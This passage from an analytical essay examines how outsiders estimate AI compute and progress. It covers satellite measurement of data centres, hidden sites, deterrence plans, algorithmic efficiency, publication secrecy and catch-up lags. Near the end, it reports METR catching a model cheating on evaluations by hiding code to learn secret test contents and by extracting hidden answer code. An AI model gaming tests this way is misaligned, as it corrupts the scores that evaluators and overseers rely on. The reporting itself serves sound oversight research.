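The evidence behind that figure is thin. In two cases the analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, and their estimates were almost exact. In others they had only a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of it. But the errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so these comparisons probably overstate its accuracy. According to manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

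Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another produces large errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW. That was unrealistic for a building of that size, so the analysts noticed the mistake: the units were air-cooled condensers. They might have missed a similar mistake that gave a believable number. The cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

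Comparing independent sources is the best protection against error. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Its forecasts have been less reliable than its measurements. In November 2025 it expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026 and Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents that year. A year later Colossus 2 had 1.1 million. Prometheus was not among the five largest sites by IT power, the smallest of which had 473 MW, so its total power was well short of 1 GW. Owners change their plans, and a permit records only what they intended when they applied.

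Coverage has grown quickly. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mainly in the United States, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Sites below 100 MW are numerous and could together hold a significant amount of compute. Still, the half of compute that nobody has mapped matters to an outsider trying to find out whether a particular country or company has more than it admits.

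### Huawei's site at Horinger

The method is harder to apply in China, where public records are scarcer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, which can be told apart by their cooling equipment. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. The south zone's roofs had many more units. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the average server, and so need more cooling, which led Cottier and Bye to conclude that the north zone probably holds ordinary computers. In the other two zones they found four apparently finished buildings with dense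 cooling, and estimated their IT power at 286 MW.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation. The analysts expected the fourth to open in December, based on a local government notice that it had passed a completion step in September.

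A building can have more cooling than its servers need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore reduces its cooling-based estimate of capacity to about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger area, and puts the three working buildings at 170 MW. Cottier and Bye estimate that these buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's estimated sales and a four-month delay between sale and installation. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

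That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2. The uncertainty is large, but even the top of the interval is only 13 percent, so the gap would still be large. Comparing power alone would have made the gap look smaller, since Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

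A ranking of data centres is a poor guide to how much compute a country's developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead added up legally imported chips, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Horinger, one of China's largest sites, would hold about 3 percent of that.

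Rented chips make up the biggest share, at about 1 million H100-equivalents, and many of them are in Southeast Asia, so images of China don't show them. Smuggled chips add about 450,000, with a range from under 200,000 to more than 1.3 million, and they look like any other chips from above. The smuggling estimate depends heavily on which cases have become public. After news broke of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same total. This is mildly reassuring, though both estimates have wide ranges.

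### Checking what companies announce

Satellite imagery provides stronger evidence when there is a specific claim to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* makes this case with two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report is a practitioner's demonstration of the method, not an independent audit.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground at Ajman on a site that would have 100 MW of capacity and be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement showed a marked perimeter and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion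 in late August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company also moved its completion date for the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better than the original schedule.

The other site is the first Colossus in Memphis, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built before Colossus 2. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines to generate power, but in April 2025 photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

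The report also tested an estimate of electrical capacity at Colossus. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, the amount the utility had already announced it would supply. Epoch AI's own estimates for the site, roughly 200 to 500 MW, were consistent with the published 300 MW but much less precise.

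In late 2024 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute, because it is hard to tell from them the number and type of chips or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that satellites cannot see the chips, but replies that the images can be used to verify construction and visible equipment independently and to make broad estimates of capacity.

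The reply is sound, but it defends a narrower claim than the one Pilz and Heim attacked. Epoch AI has since shown that cooling equipment can reveal a site's power capacity more precisely than their doubts might suggest. Their doubts about identifying the type of chip still hold, since the table above relies on sales records for that. Capacity is also only an upper limit on consumption, and Epoch AI says the data centres it tracks typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

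### Could a large site go unnoticed?

Satellites are better at measuring a known data centre than at finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists judges satellite imagery badly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI's database has 96 sites, but most came from a tip or an announcement, so it does not show that satellites can find unknown ones.

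Researchers who study how states could verify an agreement on AI have to take hidden data centres seriously, because a state that meant to cheat would not announce its sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verification system must establish, among other things, that there are no hidden data centres. They describe six main ways of checking compliance: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements. Heim co-wrote the report, so he seems to still have his earlier doubts.

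Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic about monitoring the buildings. They expect satellites to spot construction but not to distinguish AI data centres from others, and they recommend tracking the chips. The Horinger campus is partial evidence against their view, because the likely AI buildings there could be told apart from their neighbours by the density of their cooling. But Cottier and Bye already knew that Huawei made AI servers and had installed them on that campus.

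Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can find most sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size, because cooling towers and large chiller plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings at or below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A small building with a large array of towers therefore stands out. At a tenth of that computing power, a site's cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

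Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold is based on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can narrow the search for AI data centres, but they can't show that a customer is running AI. A utility can easily notice a constant load of 10 MW, though Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded that level. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mines.

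Deliberate concealment weakens all these conclusions. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They use chip production figures to set a rough upper limit on how much could be hidden, much as other analysts use plutonium stocks to cap estimates of warhead numbers. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, since the largest known site holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

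A hidden rival to Colossus 2 seems very unlikely. It would need around a hundred times the power above which Clymer's program found every site, and a large part of the world's unaccounted-for chips. A hidden site a tenth the size of Colossus 2 is conceivable, and how much it could achieve would depend on algorithmic efficiency, which images cannot show.

### Who is using the building

Even someone who could measure a data centre perfectly often couldn't tell who uses it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from Amazon, Oracle and other owners, and the terms for a given site are often secret. Two developers may share a campus in proportions that neither discloses, so adding up buildings by owner does not show how much compute each developer has.

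The Omaha site is among the best documented, with cooling confirmed by a permit and chips designed by Google. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", meaning the company's AI laboratory. When compute is rented, even the user's country can be uncertain. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would give a figure.

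## The case that decisive advances leave few traces

If cloud companies published the name of every tenant and the number of chips each one rents, outsiders would know who holds the compute but not what the tenants had learned to do with it. Sceptics of infrastructure monitoring think this gap matters more than any error in counting chips. The dispute intensified in 2025, when three prominent authors proposed a way of keeping the peace that depends on rivals seeing each other's progress.

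### A deterrence plan that needs observers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect threatened states to sabotage such a project, and they think the prospect of sabotage will deter anyone from finishing one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

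In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying on a developer's messages, staff phones and buildings. Next come covert attacks that spoil a training run, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then missiles. To use any of this, a state has to know which project to attack and when. The three authors think large sites are easy to find. Satellites could readily spot a giant government project in the desert, and burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They expect states to learn the rest mainly through espionage, and write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. They also want states to open data centres to inspection, so that nobody attacks one that merely serves customers.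 They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold replied that the plan relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres, which may be poor proxies for progress. New algorithms, model architectures and better ways of learning from data could matter as much and are much harder to observe. His example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model surprised investors in January 2025.

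Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI progress. In a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when in fact it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington then sabotages a harmless project and China retaliates. In a missed breakthrough, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new architecture, and the United States does nothing until it is too late. A state that lowers its threshold for alarm will miss fewer breakthroughs but attack more harmless projects. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and counting more chips helps little if chips are the wrong evidence.

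He also doubts that observers could keep up. A breakthrough might arrive faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it, and at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some across several sites. Spying meant only to monitor a rival is hard to tell apart from spying meant to steal its methods.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that this risk comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist with or without their deterrence plan. They add that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to steal secrets, and that under most projections observers would have months or years to react.

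Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) are right that AI progress would be hard to observe even without MAIM, but that doesn't make it any easier to observe. The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. A company could begin one on its existing chips in its existing buildings, and satellite images would show the same cooling towers as before. A spy might notice the change, but private analysts, who can lawfully see only what the company leaves in public view, probably would not.

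### What the chips are doing

Developers use the same chips to train new models, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to answer customers' requests with finished models. All three heat the building, so outsiders cannot tell from the cooling equipment which is going on.

According to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for serving customers or for the training runs behind its released models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spent far more on experiments than on final training runs. An outsider cannot tell from electricity use whether an experiment failed or produced a valuable new method.

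In China the type of chip may also matter. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve customers with Huawei's chips and keep their scarcer Nvidia chips for training. Huawei has trained some models on its own chips, but every run it had disclosed by then used only several thousand of them. If the tenants of Huawei's Horinger campus follow the same plan, its estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents are better evidence of how many people can use Chinese models than of how good the next one will be. If Huawei's software has improved enough since 2025, the opposite could be true. Even an analyst who had measured the site perfectly would need other evidence to know which is the case.

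Over a weekend, a company can switch chips from serving customers to training a model, without any construction or new permits.

### GPT-5 and the loose link between compute and capability

Until 2025, an observer who somehow learned how much compute went into a training run could have judged the resulting model's capabilities fairly well, at least for OpenAI, which had used about a hundred times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), its final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, the model before it, yet it did better on many useful tasks.

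Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from a huge amount of text. In post-training, it practises on narrower tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of training models to reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training unusually productive. In an illustration by Epoch AI using round numbers, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, cutting the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million.

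OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could manage under pressure from rivals. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

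People who track data centres can reasonably reply that OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. An analyst who watched the buildings would have correctly seen OpenAI's effort growing. The mistake would have been to treat the size of a training run as a measure of the resulting model.

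Comparisons between developers show how large that mistake can be. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI published these figures in May 2026, with compute in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
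| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | no estimate | 158 |

Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 have nearly the same score, with overlapping margins of error, but Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute if the estimates are right. The real gap is probably smaller. Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative, and Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, when its developer could learn from others. Chinese models also tend to do better on well-known public tests than on unfamiliar ones. Even with generous allowance for all this, ranking the developers by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

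### What a better method is worth

Researchers usually estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency by measuring how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, dates from 2024 and is now outdated. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered only pre-training. Gains from post-training have since become central. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave a higher rate that was still broadly consistent with earlier work. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, included post-training and gave a new best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×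 per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a still higher estimate.

The range is so wide because the data are poor. Researchers need to know how much compute each model used, which developers seldom disclose, and they need a test that stays useful for years, but most become too easy within a few. One method draws a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute. It sometimes has only a handful of points, and it has produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Parker Whitfill, another critic of the 2024 study, noted that it treats all developers as equally good at any moment, and argued that the true rate could therefore be up to nine times lower.

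Still, the numbers are good enough to show what an unpublished method might be worth. If methods improve at a steady yearly rate, then a developer who is some months ahead of everyone else has an advantage equal to this much extra compute:

Value of a lead = (yearly gain) ^ (months ahead ÷ 12)

With threefold annual gains, a six-month lead is equivalent to having 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times the compute. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and leads.

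| Yearly gain in efficiency | 4 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3× (the 2024 estimate) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 3.7 | 7.1 | 13.6 |

Epoch AI's measurements of a site's power are typically off by a factor of 1.4. A six-month lead in methods makes a bigger difference than that error if methods improve more than about twofold a year, and nearly all the rates in Ho's interval are above that.

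Because of measurement error, a developer with an estimated 100,000 H100-equivalents could really have anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000. If it may also have a secret six-month lead in efficiency, and efficiency triples each year, its compute could be worth as much as 71,000 to 242,000 chips used by its rivals. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the top of the range rises to about 440,000. Sharper satellite images would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from measurement.

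This arithmetic probably overstates the value of the secret method, because the published rates mostly describe catching up. Developers can reach a known level with less compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of the compute. Such savings count as efficiency in the statistics, but they do little for a company at the frontier, which has no better model to copy. Ho also suspects that better training data explain much of the gain. Data leave a faint trace, since companies buy much of their data from suppliers, one of which, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. An outsider could learn from this that developers were buying data, but not what they had bought or how well it worked.

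Some methods also help more when a developer has more compute. Ho describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. The experiments were tiny by industry standards, so the exact numbers shouldn't be relied on. But if the pattern holds, an observer who can see only large data centres is at least watching the places where a secret method would matter most.

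These rates are often confused with another Epoch AI figure, a September 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running a finished model on a test, whereas the rates above concern the compute needed to create the model. The price also falls when chips get cheaper or competition cuts profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes by looking only at open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, and attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. Anyone can follow prices because they are public, but outsiders have no comparable record of a company's best unpublished training method.

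### Two precedents for hidden knowledge

Mathematical knowledge can stay secret for a long time even when products based on it are widely used. IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used around the world. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that appear more often than they would by chance. These differences reveal parts of the key.

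The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, also knew of the method. IBM strengthened DES against it and, after talks with the agency, kept its reasons secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage over other countries. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method around 1990, about sixteen years after IBM had it, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well.

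The attack had left a trace, because the defence against it sat in eight tables of numbers that anyone could read in the published standard. In 1976, Martin Hellman and his colleagues at Stanford studied the tables and found structure that nobody would explain. They suspected a trapdoor, a weakness put there on purpose, but the structure was part of the defence.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from a lack of published papers that the Americans must be working on an atomic bomb in secret. He had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and was surprised that foreign scientists did not respond. While serving in the air force, he looked through recent American and British journals in a university library and found that papers on nuclear fission had stopped and that the field's leading scientists were no longer publishing. That April he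 wrote to Stalin with his conclusion and said the Soviet Union should start its own project.

He was right, although the silence could also have arisen because many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb, so historians disagree about how much his letter mattered. From the silence, he could tell that a project probably existed, but not how far it had got or which route to a bomb it had chosen.

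Flyorov's method needs a field that used to publish freely and then stopped. AI was such a field until a few years ago.

### How far companies have stopped publishing

Researchers at Google described the transformer in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the mix of text it was trained on. In March 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published test scores but not the details of how it trained the model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back generative AI papers it considered strategic, in some cases for six months.

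Outsiders' records of frontier models now have gaps. Epoch AI's May 2026 figures include a "speculative" compute estimate for GPT-5 but none for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several of the newest Chinese models also lack estimates, so some gaps may only mean that nobody has calculated them yet.

Companies that once gave their models away have also become less committed to doing so. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, praised open models in a July 2024 essay. By April 2026 Meta had backed away from that strategy, though it planned to release open versions of its next models eventually. Alibaba, one of the main Chinese suppliers of open models, had shown signs of moving towards closed ones.

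A modern Flyorov would probably learn little from the silence of the American companies. They all stopped publishing at about the same time, for ordinary commercial reasons, so one company's silence does not suggest a particular discovery. Silence would be more informative where people still publish. If a Chinese laboratory that usually explains its methods in detail suddenly stopped, or if a group of researchers working on one narrow problem all stopped publishing at once, an analyst would have a reason to look harder. Even then, the analyst could not easily tell a breakthrough from a loss of interest in publishing or a change of employer.

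### How ideas spread anyway

Those who doubt that secrets last in AI point out that rivals have repeatedly caught up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* says that "nothing stays secret forever" and describes the history of language models as a series of eras, in each of which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance and the others then work out what it did and close the gap.

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines how methods spread between AI developers. Researchers gossip, and they take ideas with them when they change jobs. Others reconstruct a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. Knowing that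 something is possible may help a great deal, because a laboratory that has seen a rival succeed will put more effort into a problem it might otherwise have dropped.

Distillation is a more direct route. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of training models on Claude's outputs. Ho estimates that MiniMax, one of the three, may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. In an earlier case, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil a strong reasoning model. He thinks distillation could cut the compute needed to approach frontier performance several times over.

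But he doubts that any of this makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Ideas also flow from small laboratories to large ones, so both gain. Someone who learned a rival's method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, while the rival kept advancing. New methods tend to come from those with the most compute, because testing an idea properly means trying it at scale. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from Google or OpenAI.

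If discovery follows compute, people who watch data centres can use a map of the large sites to tell roughly where the next secret method is likely to appear. But they would have had no warning of o1 from such a map.

### How long it takes rivals to catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and test it as much as they like, so its abilities cannot stay hidden for long. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones is therefore a useful measure of how long an advantage lasts.

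In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It has also found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Other evaluators find longer delays, largely because they use different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Based on DeepSeek's own reported results, the gap was about two months. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, and two were not public. The Chinese model kept up well on familiar public tests. It and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each solved 96 percent of the problems from a 2024 university mathematics contest. But on a private test of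 rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

CAISI also combined its tests into a single scale, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high. An observer who relied on public scores would have thought the two countries were much closer.

The delay also depends on the skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks in the summer of 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of six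 to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be gaining. But the comparison doesn't extend to the large jump in hacking ability that the institute saw in two closed models in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind at hacking.

Claims that the gap has closed also need careful checking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the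 model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. Since Amodei's estimate was about hacking, the release did little to contradict it.

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, far less than the sixteen years the NSA's secret lasted. They suggest that a released advance seldom gives its owner a long advantage. Eight months may still be long enough for a surprise if the advance is large and the response takes years. China was building its silo field at Yumen for about fifteen months before anyone outside reported it, and the discovery did not give anyone enough time to build a matching force.

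### What the lag cannot show

All these figures start the clock on the day a company releases a model. The company had the model before that, sometimes for months, and its rivals also hold theirs for a while before release. The real distance between two developers is therefore:

Real lead = measured lag + leader's release gap − follower's release gap

The release gap is the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its public release. If the measured lag between two developers' public releases is eight months, and the release gap is three months for the leader and one month for the follower, the leader's real lead is ten months. Outsiders can measure the lag between public releases fairly well, but they often do not know the release gaps. A leader that kept its models longer before release would widen its real lead without changing the published figure.

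The lag is also measured by comparing scores, and two models can reach the same score using different methods. A developer that catches up by training on the answers of a rival's model copies some of that model's abilities without necessarily learning the method that produced them. When the rival applies that method to a larger model, the gap opens again, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier figures.

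Most of the channels that Ho describes also depend on release. Rivals set out to copy o1 because OpenAI had shown it publicly, and a company can collect 100 billion tokens only from a model it can query. Ho notes that leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers, which would make distillation difficult. Gossip and job changes would still spread ideas between companies, as they do now. But a laboratory that kept its best model private, paid its researchers enough to stay and published nothing would close off most of the routes by which others have caught up. The lags measured so far come almost entirely from companies that were competing to sell their models.

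## Models and test results that stay inside the companies

Before a company releases a model, its staff test and use it, and what they learn is often the best evidence of how fast AI is advancing. Outsiders can observe even less of this evidence than of a training run.

### Why a test score is hard to see

To evaluate a model, testers run it on a set of tasks for hours or days, on chips the company already has, and save the score in a file. They don't need to clear land or apply for a permit, which outsiders could notice. An outsider can learn the score only from the file or from someone who has read it.

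Even an outsider who had a model's test score might misread it, because the score depends on how the testers worked. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools (METR, 2026). In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how many such attempts METR detected and how it counted them. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

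Developers have similar trouble with their own models. Anthropic described this in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model scored so high on many of the most concrete tests that those tests were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied more on noisy trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, the company also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

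Staff could also overestimate a model. In the first weeks of internal use, some employees credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but these claims did not hold up, according to passages of the model card reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. A spy who had read only the employees' early messages would have overstated the model's abilities.

Developers also choose what to publish and when. Anthropic concluded that people, not AI, had made the research advances behind Mythos Preview. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with those people, but it said this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive. A company reveals little to rivals by publishing its score on a well-known test, but it has much more reason to withhold results that would point them to a new method, and those results would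 be the most useful as warning.

### Why models matter before release

Until recently, most safety testing focused on public release. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its parameters, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent working on the company's own systems can pursue goals that nobody intended. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before their staff began using a model widely, and to disclose what they found. It accepted that they need not disclose everything at once, since secrecy gives some protection against theft.

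*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users, gives an economic reason to expect more secrecy. It argues that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their work helps the leading company pull further ahead. The company may therefore prefer using the model to selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues think it likely that companies will keep a growing number of systems in internal deployment, meaning available only to the organisation that developed them, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about what companies are doing.

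*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release. The models a company uses for research today affect what it can sell next year and how soon. Someone who tests only public models therefore sees the effects of internal use after it has happened.

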